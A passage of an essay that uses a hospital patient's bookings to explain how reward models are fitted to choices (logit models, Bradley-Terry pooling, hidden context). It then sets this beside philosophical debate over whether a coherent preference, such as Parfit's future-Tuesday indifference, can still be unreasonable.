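They also applied it to intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. With all the recorded measurements, a standard fit matched 63.2% of the clinicians' decisions and the adjusted one matched 89.4%, with an average adjustment of 5.63. With only the time of each decision, the standard fit matched 54.8% and the adjusted one 90.2%, with an average adjustment of 13.66. Adding measurements that carry little information about treatment barely changed the result.

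The jump to about 90% is not evidence that the clinicians were right, because with large enough adjustments the method could match any sequence of actions, including a careless one. The size of the adjustments is more informative, but unless the clinicians were close to optimal, it measures their mistakes as well as the missing information. The method also can't recover the missing facts. In the patient's case, it might show that something unrecorded favours Tuesdays in certain weeks, but it would not identify her sister's car as the reason.

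### Comparisons pooled from many people

The records can also omit who made each choice. Developers usually fit a language model's reward model to comparisons pooled from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is unavailable to the model being fitted. When people want different things, the identity of the person who made each comparison is hidden context.

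Suppose the hospital asks a hundred patients to compare thirty minutes on Tuesday, ten on Wednesday and twenty on Wednesday, and none of them makes a mistake. Sixty have a lift only on Tuesdays, so they rank Tuesday first, then Wednesday's ten minutes, then Wednesday's twenty. The other forty can come on any day and just want less pain, so they rank Wednesday's ten minutes first, then Wednesday's twenty, then Tuesday.

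| Session | Preferred to Tuesday's thirty | Preferred to Wednesday's ten | Preferred to Wednesday's twenty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, thirty minutes | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Wednesday, ten minutes | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| Wednesday, twenty minutes | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The totals are the sessions' Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to pooled comparisons ranks the options in exactly this way if people compare every pair equally often. As with the taxi routes, the predicted and observed totals agree at the best fit, so for every option a

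Σ predicted share choosing a over b = Σ observed share choosing a over b, summed over the other options b

The right side is a's Borda count divided by the number of people. The predicted shares increase with a's score, so the option with the highest Borda count also gets the highest score.

Wednesday's ten minutes therefore gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of the 100 patients would choose it over Tuesday's thirty minutes, but only 40% would. The result also depends on Wednesday's twenty minutes, an option that nobody ranks first. If the hospital had not asked about that option, Tuesday's thirty minutes would have scored higher than Wednesday's ten.

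The Bradley-Terry formula describes one person with one set of scores, so it can represent disagreement between people only as noise in that person's choices. It therefore can't distinguish two groups of patients who choose differently because their circumstances differ from one patient who chooses carelessly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and a cautious program could avoid options that some people would find very bad, even if those options have a high average score. They link hidden context to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. They leave open when the estimated distributions are accurate. Even with an accurate distribution, the hospital would learn only that its patients disagree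 about Tuesdays. It would need information beyond their choices to find out whether they differ in what they want, how they get to the hospital or how carefully they read the booking page.

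## Can a coherent preference be unreasonable?

Suppose the hospital learns everything that its patient's bookings could not show. Her sister can drive her on any day, and the patient knows how long every session lasts and compares her options carefully. When a nurse asks why she keeps choosing the longer session, she answers that pain on a future Tuesday doesn't matter to her. In that case, the zero the program fitted to her Tuesdays is correct.

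Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can justify calling a coherent preference unreasonable, and they have mostly argued about it using hypothetical people with unusual preferences.

### The cases

David Hume thought that a preference could not itself be contrary to reason. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. He said the same of choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, and of preferring what he admits is the lesser good for himself. He argued that we use reason to find out what is true, and a passion is neither true nor false, so reason has nothing to correct. He did allow that a passion can rest on a false belief, and that people can choose means that won't get them what they want.

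John Rawls also used his example to defend a permissive view of what is good for a person. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined an otherwise intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. Rawls had defined a person's good, roughly, as what the most rational plan of life for that person would achieve, and the case shows that this definition puts no limit on what the plan contains. He first considered whether the man might be neurotic, or might have learned early in life to avoid other people. He concluded that if the man simply enjoys counting, then counting is good for him. This enjoyment makes the man much easier to understand than the patient, who doesn't enjoy her Tuesdays.

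Elizabeth Anscombe doubted that we can make sense of every supposed desire. In *Intention* (1957) she imagined a man who asks for a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, replies that he just wants it. She was arguing against the view that a person can want anything at all, even if they see nothing desirable in it. If the man said that he liked the smell of the river, we would understand him. Without some answer of this kind, she thought, we can't understand him as wanting the mud. She is questioning whether he has the desire, which is different from calling the desire irrational.

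The patient's preference comes from a passage in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Richard Chappell quotes in *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007). Parfit describes a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he always prefers "great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day". Parfit added that the man has no false beliefs about time or himself. He knows that the pain will be just as bad and that he will be the one who feels it, so neither of Hume's two criticisms applies. Parfit wanted to show that a preference can still be irrational because of where it draws a line. His within-a-mile altruist draws a similar line in space, caring about the welfare of everyone within a mile of him but not about anyone a step beyond that.

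Allan Gibbard's two characters are coherent by definition. The coherent anorexic, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), would rather starve to death than have a fuller figure, and would still want this after learning every relevant fact and thinking it through. Gibbard used the case against theories that define a rational desire as one that survives full information. These theories imply that the starvation is rational, yet someone who knows all the same facts can deny this and still make sense. The coherent Caligula appears in a 1999 article on the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that anyone who acts for reasons must value other people to be consistent. Caligula's only aim is to make others suffer as much as possible, and Gibbard could find no inconsistency in him.

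### Checking the axioms

We can write the patient's preferences on a Monday as a utility function. Let T be the minutes of pain that an outcome brings on future Tuesdays, and D the minutes that it brings on all other future days:

u = −wT − D, with w = 0

Let U be the expected utility of a lottery. She prefers whichever lottery has the higher U, and her ranking satisfies each of the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

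- Completeness and transitivity hold because every lottery gets a single number. Any two numbers can be compared, and they never form a cycle.
- Continuity holds because, whenever U(A) > U(B) > U(C), she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability q = (U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)) and C otherwise.
- Independence holds because mixing A and B with the same chance of C changes the difference between them from U(A) − U(B) to q(U(A) − U(B)), where q is now the probability of not getting C. The sign stays the same.

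Suppose A is an hour of pain on Tuesday, B is ten minutes on Wednesday and C is twenty minutes on Wednesday. Their utilities are 0, −10 and −20, so q is one half. She finds ten minutes on Wednesday as good as a gamble with equal chances of an hour on Tuesday and twenty minutes on Wednesday. An ordinary patient would find both possible results of that gamble worse than the ten minutes.

None of these steps depends on w, so they work equally well for a patient who minds every minute of pain the same (w = 1) and one who enjoys pain on Tuesdays (w = −1). Caligula's preferences are also coherent if his utility is the total suffering of everyone else, and so are those of a man whose utility is the number of blades of grass he has counted.

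### When Tuesday arrives

Parfit's hedonist is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he cares about his pain in the normal way, so if the patient is like him, her utilities change at midnight:

| Session | Utility on Monday | Utility on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's hour | 0 | −60 |
| Wednesday's ten minutes | −10 | −10 |

Both columns satisfy the axioms, which govern how a person ranks things at one time and don't require Tuesday's ranking to match Monday's. But the change in ranking can cost her money. Suppose she holds a booking for Wednesday and the hospital charges a dollar for each change. On Monday she pays a dollar to move to Tuesday's hour, and just after midnight she pays another to move back. She has lost two dollars and has the session she started with. If she foresees this on Monday, she can keep the Wednesday booking, or find a way to make the Tuesday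 one impossible to cancel so that she can't switch back when her preference changes.

Making the patient's indifference permanent would remove her inconsistency over time, but it would hardly seem an improvement. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) describes Garfield, who has a permanent attitude of this kind. He hates pain on Mondays, although it feels no different from pain on other days. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. When he learns that a forgotten, painful childhood accident happened on a Tuesday, he is relieved that it wasn't a Monday. His ranking never changes, so nobody can exploit him by offering to rebook his operation, but most people would still find his preference defective.

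Preferences also commonly change over time, and many of these changes don't seem as strange. Parfit (1983), in *Rationality and Time*, describes deciding to wrench a plaster off his leg in five minutes' time, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes. He also imagines waking up in hospital, unsure which of two patients he is. One had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, and the other will have one hour later today. A drug makes patients forget the operation, so he can't tell from memory. He would strongly prefer to be the one who suffered for ten hours, and he expects most people to agree. Before either operation, presumably, almost anyone would choose one hour over ten. The preference reverses once the ten hours are in the past, and few people call that irrational.

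So inconsistency over time can't fully explain the reaction to the patient. It explains how she could lose two dollars, but what is odd about her is already present on Monday, before anything has changed.

### Is the line arbitrary?

Parfit explained that the patient's concern depends on a "purely positional" property, which draws an arbitrary line. He was an objectivist about reasons, so he thought they are based on value, whereas subjectivists think they are based on desire. In his view, agony on a future Tuesday gives the patient a reason to avoid it whether or not she cares, and she fails to respond to that reason.

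To support this, objectivists need to show that the day of the week is the wrong kind of fact to care about. Pointing out that a pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday isn't enough, because Parfit himself had shown in 1983 that this argument proves too much. He imagined Proximus, who postpones pains even when he knows that waiting will make them much worse. A believer in self-interest tells Proximus that a pain is no less painful because it comes later. Proximus can reply that a pain is also no less painful because someone else feels it, yet the believer in self-interest cares far more about his own. As Podgorski points out, most parents care more about their own child's pain than a stranger's, and few of us think this is irrational.

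In Podgorski's version of the argument, a rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, and the day on which a pain falls is an arbitrary difference. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. Preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla isn't irrational by this standard, because people who prefer chocolate usually like its taste more, which is a reason. The patient doesn't find Tuesday's pain any more pleasant. She also isn't scheduling every unpleasant thing for one day to keep the rest of the week clear, a possibility that a commenter raised with Chappell. As another commenter replied, someone doing that would still want the Tuesday session to be as short as possible. The hospital could test for this by offering the patient two Tuesday sessions that differ only in length.

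Podgorski thinks this is the best argument against caring about the day of the week for its own sake, but finds that it conflicts with several popular views. Followers of Hume deny that there are any reasons for basic preferences. A milder view is that some grounds for a preference are neutral, so a person may have the preference without any reason for it, just as an act can be morally permissible when nothing counts for or against it. And if desires themselves provide reasons, the patient's indifference could justify itself. If a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants, then avoiding Wednesdays is in one way better for the patient because she wants to avoid them, and that gives her a reason to want it. Defenders of this view of well-being often count only desires about a person's own life, or only those that would survive full information, but the patient's desire could pass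 both tests.

A preference that supplies its own reason is suspicious. The agent's original indifference can't have been based on a reason that didn't exist until she was indifferent. Podgorski replies that she could start out indifferent for no reason and later hold the same preference because satisfying it is good for her.

Calling the patient imprudent does not avoid these problems. If a rational person must always prefer what is best for herself, then people who make sacrifices for others or for their art are irrational too. If a rational person only has to care about her own good to some extent, the patient can do that and also care about which day it is. Some philosophers therefore define a "prudential rationality" concerned only with self-interest. Podgorski compares this to inventing a "Monday-prudential rationality" concerned only with what happens on Mondays. Anyone can define such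 a standard, but that does not give the patient a reason to follow it.

### Reasons that start from desires

Parfit's best-known argument against subjectivism, in *On What Matters* (2011), starts from the claim that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. Yet someone might have no present desire that avoiding it would serve. If all reasons come from present desires, that person would have no reason to avoid the agony. Parfit concluded that subjectivism is false.

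Bernard Williams would have accepted the step about the agony but not the conclusion. In *Internal and External Reasons*, he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach a motive for doing it by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. Deliberation can correct her beliefs, so a man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol, even if he thinks it is gin. It can also help her notice conflicts between her aims or imagine an outcome more vividly. But if nothing she cares about could lead her to mind pain on a Tuesday, Williams's view implies that she has no reason to avoid it. He accepted similar conclusions about people who don't care about their own needs. He also warned that it is a strong assumption that deliberation couldn't lead someone to such a motive, and that we can rarely be confident it is true of anyone.

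Williams thought we could call a man selfish, brutal and many other things for treating his wife badly, even if nothing in the man's motives could lead him to treat her better. He ruled out only the charge that the man had a reason to behave differently and ignored it. A nurse who agrees with Williams can similarly say that the patient's preference is bizarre and will hurt her.

David Sobel offers subjectivists a way to agree with Parfit about agony. During Tuesday's hour the patient will want the pain to stop, so she will then have a reason to stop it. Under Sobel's "transfer principle", as Shemmer states it in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (2020), a person who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help bring it about. Her future desire therefore gives her a reason on Monday to book Wednesday, even though she doesn't yet care. Since Sobel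 counts disliking a sensation as a kind of desire, he can say this about anyone who will be in agony, including a person whose views about Tuesdays never change.

Shemmer objects that a subjectivist has to justify the transfer principle by what people care about, and that it is circular to include their future concerns before showing that those concerns matter now. Sobel argues that the patient is the same person on Tuesday as on Monday, so her reasons belong to her at both times. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years is also his, but that doesn't mean he should celebrate it today. The principle also has unwelcome results. Suppose you expect to lose all your intellectual interests and devote your life to making money, and the prospect doesn't appeal to you now. According to the principle, you already have a reason to help your future self get rich.

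Shemmer thinks future reasons count now in some cases but not others. People are often wrong about what they currently care about, so it can make sense to adopt a stable policy of treating certain future concerns as if they already mattered. This reasoning applies well to real patients, since someone who says on Monday that she doesn't mind Tuesday's pain may have misunderstood her own concerns. It does less to explain the reaction to Parfit's hedonist, who isn't wrong about what he cares about.

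### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) gives the most direct defence of the patient. She argues that what a person has reason to do follows from that person's own values, so a perfectly coherent eccentric is not making a mistake. Street claims that we think otherwise because we haven't imagined the eccentric in enough detail.

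Chappell sets out Street's two versions of the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). In the first, the hedonist's attitude changes at midnight, as Parfit described. His earlier self schemes to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the scheme. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, and we may be reacting to the harm one does to the other. In the second version, the hedonist, called Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. Because of an odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from his pain on those days, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. Street thinks Indy is not obviously irrational.

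Chappell agrees that Indy seems fairly sensible, but thinks this is because he hardly suffers on Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because his pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences may therefore reflect a difference in how the pain feels. We should instead imagine someone who cares about Tuesdays as such. If she mistook a Tuesday for a Wednesday, she would find the pain as agonising as on any other day.

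Chappell separates the two by offering Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine produces the suffering and controls the whole experience. It can make Indy believe that Tuesday is Wednesday, so detachment wouldn't help him. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he wasn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer seems sensible.

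This is a good argument against using Indy to make the patient look reasonable. It's weaker as an argument that she is unreasonable, because Street could accept that a truly indifferent person would choose intense suffering from the machine on Tuesday and still say that the choice follows from that person's values. Chappell would then be relying on the intuition that the choice is irrational, and Street doesn't trust that intuition. The exchange at least suggests that the hospital should ask whether the patient becomes detached from her pain on Tuesdays. If she does, she has an ordinary reason to book them, and the program's features have failed to measure how much she suffers.

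### Smith's demand for a system

Michael Smith tried to show that a preference like the patient's is irrational without relying on Parfit's kind of reasons. In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith rejects both Parfit's objectivism and his arguments against subjectivism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he proposes that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. To be fully rational, she must have true beliefs and make her desires systematic. We look for general principles that explain and unify our particular beliefs, and Smith thought we should treat our desires in the same way, dropping those that don't fit and adding more general ones that would justify the rest.

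The patient wants to avoid pain on every day except Tuesday. A general desire to avoid pain would explain each of these daily desires and remove the exception. In *Examples of Irrational Desires*, Chappell gives a similar argument and calls the Tuesday exception ad hoc. He extends the argument to morality, claiming that even an amoralist has some reason to be moral, because someone who values himself and his friends for their own sake would have a more unified set of desires if he valued everyone.

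One of Chappell's commenters objects that the charge of arbitrariness has no clear stopping point. If it is arbitrary to leave out Tuesdays, it may also be arbitrary to leave out other people, then other organisms, and then every emotion besides happiness. The simplest and most unified preference would rank every outcome equally. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an observer who prefers simple explanations of behaviour would place this same indifference among the top candidates. Chappell replies that some distinctions matter and others don't. Preferring happiness to misery isn't arbitrary, because if there are any normative reasons, they surely include reasons to prefer happiness.

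That reply is sensible, but it no longer derives the verdict from coherence alone, because we have to know which distinctions matter before we can tell which set of desires is more unified in the relevant way. Podgorski makes a related point about the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who treats the rule against arbitrary preferences as an elementary requirement of consistency. A cycle of preferences like the stamp collector's is inconsistent. Preferring apples to oranges for no reason may be objectionable, but it doesn't conflict with anything else the person wants. The same is true of the patient's exception for Tuesdays.

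Smith could answer that unity is only one consideration to balance against others, as it is when we revise our beliefs. He also expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires. But he would need to explain why a coherent Caligula would come to share those desires. Wanting everyone else to suffer is a very general desire, and Caligula could probably use it to explain most of what he does. If he must first value something other than suffering, Smith's test alone cannot show him his mistake.

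### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's case matters most for anyone who fits a reward function to behaviour. In *Putting Rationality in its Place* (1993), he imagined being disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off. He doesn't want to hear music or the news, or to break a silence, and he sees nothing good about the radios being on. Quinn was arguing against the view that a desire, understood as a mere disposition to act, gives a person even a weak reason to act on it. He thought that he would have no reason at all to turn on the radios.

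Suppose someone watches the man pass 100 rooms, each with a silent radio that takes a minute's extra walking to reach. He turns on 90 of them. Suppose also that, when no radios are involved, he chooses a route that is ten minutes shorter nine times out of ten. As with the patient's ordinary days, the logit choice model then gives each minute a cost of 0.22. Let r be the reward for turning on a radio:

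r − 0.22 = ln 9 = 2.197, so r = 2.417

The man appears to value each radio as much as saving eleven minutes of walking. More observations only make the estimate more precise. A program designed to help him might fill his house with radios and keep them all switched on, although he would see no good in it.

The observer could instead attribute the radio-man's behavior to a quirk of his planner, but it need not be a reflex, since we can imagine him looking for a socket or fetching a new fuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the simplest action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This implies that a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter. On a more careful version, which Smith has defended, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. That excludes the stutter but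 still includes the radio-man, because he would act on such beliefs. On other theories he has no such desire, because he takes no pleasure in the radios and they don't seem good to him.

The patient and the radio-man therefore pose different problems. The patient cares about avoiding pain on Wednesdays, so her fitted reward function describes something that matters to her, and the objection is that it leaves something out. The radio-man's large fitted reward doesn't correspond to anything he cares about. He has the inferred preference if a preference is a disposition to choose, but not if it requires judging or feeling that one thing is better.

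Quinn's case is less damaging to subjectivism than it may seem. Subjectivists can say that only desires that involve pleasure, attraction or some kind of endorsement give people reasons, and so agree with Quinn about the radios. But a method that uses only choices can't make this distinction, because someone who loves listening to the radio and someone in Quinn's strange state could turn on the same radios.

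### Coherent arbitrariness

All of these people are imaginary, but in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec came close to testing whether real people's preferences can be coherent without resting on reasons. The social security digits that Armstrong and Mindermann cite come from this paper. The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing they might really have to buy.

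Students whose digits were above the median offered between 57% and 107% more than the others, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest digits offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all students offered more for the better of two wines, and more for the keyboard than for a trackball. The digits seem to have set the general level of the offers, while the differences between products made sense.

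A second experiment is closer to the patient's situation because it asked people to put a price on discomfort. Students listened to an unpleasant noise, then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents in one group or 50 cents in the other. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept for noises lasting 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for about 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. A utility function fitted to either group would therefore show a sensible dislike of noise, but with a price that depended partly on an irrelevant question.

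Later attempts to repeat these results found weaker effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), found very little effect on what people would pay for ordinary goods and none on how they valued simple lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), they found a smaller difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. The original percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much irrelevant numbers usually matter.

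Even at their original size, the effects would not show that real people have preferences like the patient's. It is not unreasonable to want 60 cents, or 40, to listen to a horrible noise, but the way the students arrived at one figure rather than the other was odd. The experiments support the more modest claim that orderly choices are not good evidence that people made them for reasons.

### What a Humean can still say

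If the patient is making a mistake even though she is coherent, well informed and thinking clearly, then those qualities are not enough to make a preference reasonable. It also follows that she has at least one reason that doesn't depend on what she cares about on Monday. One convincing case is enough to refute the claim that no preference held under these conditions could be unreasonable.

The case doesn't show that Parfit was right about where reasons come from, since Sobel can explain the same verdict by what the patient will want on Tuesday. It also provides no general method for detecting unreasonable preferences. Rawls's grass-counter is at least as unusual as the patient, yet many people who think she is mistaken would let him keep counting. The difference seems to be that he enjoys what he does and she will suffer, so the judgement depends on knowing something about enjoyment and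 suffering. Whether Tuesday's pain is the same as Wednesday's also depends on how we describe the options.

A Humean can reject the intuition. Podgorski observes that the argument from arbitrariness can be reversed. If it conflicts with so many plausible theories of reasons, perhaps the patient's preference is less clearly irrational than it seems. Parfit thought her irrationality was so obvious that the theories had to be rejected. Neither side can appeal to the axioms, and both can account for most of the real patients who choose an hour of pain over ten minutes. Most of those patients will have a false belief, a practical consideration such as a ride from a sister, or some other desire that the choice frustrates.

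A Humean nurse can also reject the intuition without having to book the hour. She may care about the patient's pain even if the patient doesn't, just as she would try to stop Caligula without first proving him irrational. She would only have to admit that her objection rests on what she cares about, and that the patient could understand it perfectly and remain unmoved.

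## Does the verdict depend on how the options are described?

The patient's preferences satisfied the axioms because the utility function had separate terms for minutes of pain on Tuesdays and minutes on other days. She picks a sixty-minute session over a ten-minute one when the longer session is on a Tuesday, but would pick the ten-minute session if neither were on a Tuesday. If the hospital describes sessions only by their length, these choices would violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she chooses differently between the same two options. Whether she is coherent therefore depends on whether an hour of pain on Tuesday and an hour on Thursday count as two outcomes or one.

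### The polite guest

Describing the options in more detail is often the right response to an apparent inconsistency. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, imagines a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the fruit basket and goes without, but takes that same apple when the basket also holds a second one. His preference between that apple and nothing seems to reverse. But he is only being polite, and taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two.

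In another of Sen's examples, which Mamou (2018) discusses in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, a guest's choices form a cycle. Her host lets her choose one of two pieces of fruit and keeps the other. She picks a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one.

The dinner guest learns nothing from the new option, unlike the visitor whose friend offered cocaine. But when there is a second apple, taking the first no longer deprives anyone else.

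Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. For example, an observer who had never heard of table manners would mistake polite choices of fruit for inconsistent ones.

### Maurice's holidays

The philosopher John Broome used the same kind of case to challenge followers of Hume in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In his terms, an extreme Humean thinks no preferences are ever irrational. A moderate Humean thinks no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes the usual axioms as a formal version of the moderate view.

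Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains for home. He thinks turning them down for Rome is cultured.

His preferences form a cycle, although his reasons are quite sensible. A moderate Humean can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Home after turning down Rome involves no cowardice, and Maurice likes it best. Home after turning down the mountains is cowardly, and he likes it least. His ranking, from best to worst, is now:

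home (Rome refused), Rome, mountains, home (mountains refused)

However, the same method could be used to excuse any cyclic preferences. Filipović describes Herb, an investor who wants only a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences contain no cycle either. Anyone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can split A in this way.

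We can go further and treat an option as a different outcome whenever the person turned down something different for it. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, none of which appears in more than one choice. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons have an outcome in common, so it no longer rules out any choices that Maurice could make. Broome calls a preference "practical" if the person could actually choose between the two options, and argues that the moderate Humean has to let people have any practical preferences.

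The money pump doesn't help here. It works against the stamp collector because she pays to end up with the stamp she started with. If someone sold Maurice a similar series of exchanges, he could say that he had paid to get from a cowardly evening at home to an innocent one. As Filipović notes, the argument works only if we assume that the outcomes we should compare are things people can trade, such as stamps.

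### Requirements of indifference

To stop transitivity from becoming empty, Broome proposes a limit on which differences between outcomes count, and states it in two ways. His principle of individuation treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The second version lets us distinguish outcomes as finely as we like but adds rational requirements of indifference, which forbid preferring one outcome to another when there is no such difference between them.

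The two versions have the same effect. Suppose that looking cowardly couldn't justify a preference. Under the principle of individuation, Maurice's two evenings at home would be a single outcome, and his preferences would be cyclic again. Under a requirement of indifference, they would be two outcomes that he had to rank equally. But he ranks one above Rome and the other below the mountains, which he likes less than Rome, so he would still be irrational.

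Broome thinks these requirements are substantive and can't be derived from how a person's preferences fit together. Herb prefers buying a Fiat instead of a Renault to buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen, and this doesn't conflict with any of his other preferences. Anyone who forbids it must claim that the preference is irrational in itself, which a Humean denies. Broome therefore concludes, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

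In Broome's own theory, a difference can make two outcomes count as distinct if it changes how good they are. If refusing the mountains really would be cowardly, Maurice's evening at home is worse for it, so his preferences are rational. Filipović gives a harder case, in which Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly makes the evening worse, it's not clear why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat next to Volkswagen shouldn't make that purchase worse too. If it doesn't, Maurice can ask why he should ignore something that plainly matters to him.

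The patient would also be incoherent if rationality required her to be indifferent between an hour of pain on a Tuesday and the same hour on a Thursday, other things being equal. She prefers the Tuesday hour to ten minutes on Wednesday, and ten minutes on Wednesday to the Thursday hour, so she can't be indifferent between the two hours without violating transitivity. Parfit's verdict on future-Tuesday indifference would then follow from a test of consistency, but only because we had already decided that the day of the week doesn't matter. A Humean who rejects the verdict has no reason to accept the requirement.

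### Dividing outcomes by what the person cares about

A Humean can reply that the person's own concerns determine which outcomes are different. Maurice cares about cowardice, so his two evenings at home are different outcomes. If he didn't care what he had turned down, they would be the same outcome and his cyclic preferences would be irrational. On this view, nobody has to judge whether cowardice is worth caring about.

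James Dreier proposed a version of this reply in 1996. Maurice can never choose between the mountains and "home after turning down Rome", because if the mountains are available, staying at home means turning them down. But he can imagine what he would prefer if staying at home involved no cowardice. If he would still prefer the mountains, his ranking is intransitive even after we split "home". So transitivity still limits his preferences, as long as we include hypothetical ones.

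Mamou objects that this test can reject sensible people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing. She loves Rome even more, but she gets homesick there if she could have stayed at home. For her, the outcome to split is Rome, and she may well prefer skiing to any evening at home. To treat her fairly, we would have to ask about every hypothetical comparison or know in advance which ones mattered. Filipović has the opposite worry, that the test accepts Herb, because someone with his feelings about shares could easily have all the hypothetical preferences that transitivity requires.

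Mamou himself defends the Humean by arguing that decision theory starts from a description of the options and assumes that it includes everything the person cares about. Maurice can say that the three-outcome description is complete, in which case he is irrational, or that the four-outcome description is, in which case he isn't, but he can't say both. Decision theory doesn't determine which description is right. Mamou wants a separate theory to settle that, and he admits that the Humean could still lose the argument there.

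He also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a broadly described option is the average value of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Maurice's four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to him. If he thinks there is an even chance that staying at home would be cowardly, "home" is worth 1.5, which is less than Rome and more than the mountains. This makes his broad and detailed rankings consistent with each other. But when he chooses, he knows what he is turning down, so home is worth either 3 or 0. The theory also doesn't determine whether he should care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

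I think how much force the axioms keep under the Humean reply depends on how we find out what the person cares about. Mamou discusses an experiment in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most participants chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were 400 deaths for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. The two pairs of options have the same numbers of deaths and the same probabilities. If a participant says that only the number of deaths matters to her, we can conclude that she has contradicted herself without knowing whether she is right about what matters.

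Now suppose we have only her choices. She chose differently when the description mentioned deaths, so we could infer that she cares about the difference between "saved" and "not dead". She then counts as consistent, but so would anyone whose choices we interpreted this way. Similarly, Herb's broker can accuse him of inconsistency if Herb says he cares only about returns, but not if the broker has only a list of trades. Under the Humean reply, the axioms can show that people are inconsistent only if we have evidence of what they care about besides the choices we are testing.

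Filipović doubts that any way of separating outcomes will work, because going by the person's interests would permit almost everything, and going by anything else would require a theory of which interests count. He would rather stop separating outcomes and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. That would excuse Maurice without excusing Herb, but someone would still have to decide which domain a choice belongs to, and this seems to need the same kind of judgement.

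### The feature list

When designers choose the features of a reward function, they decide which outcomes count as different. Two sessions with the same features get the same reward, so the fitted function can't represent a preference between them. If the patient still treats them differently, the program has to attribute this to noise or to a bias in her planner.

The table shows the effect on her eighty bookings, in which she avoided Wednesday nine times in ten, whether the alternative was Tuesday or Thursday. Each row uses the logit choice model and rules out a liking for pain:

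| What the reward can depend on | Predicted share avoiding Wednesday | Explanation of her Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of pain | 50% | Noise |
| Minutes on Tuesdays; minutes on other days | 90% | She is indifferent to Tuesday's pain |
| Minutes of pain; a lift from her sister | 90% | The lift is worth thirty minutes of pain |
| The whole history before each booking | No limit on how closely it matches each choice | She wanted exactly what she booked every week |

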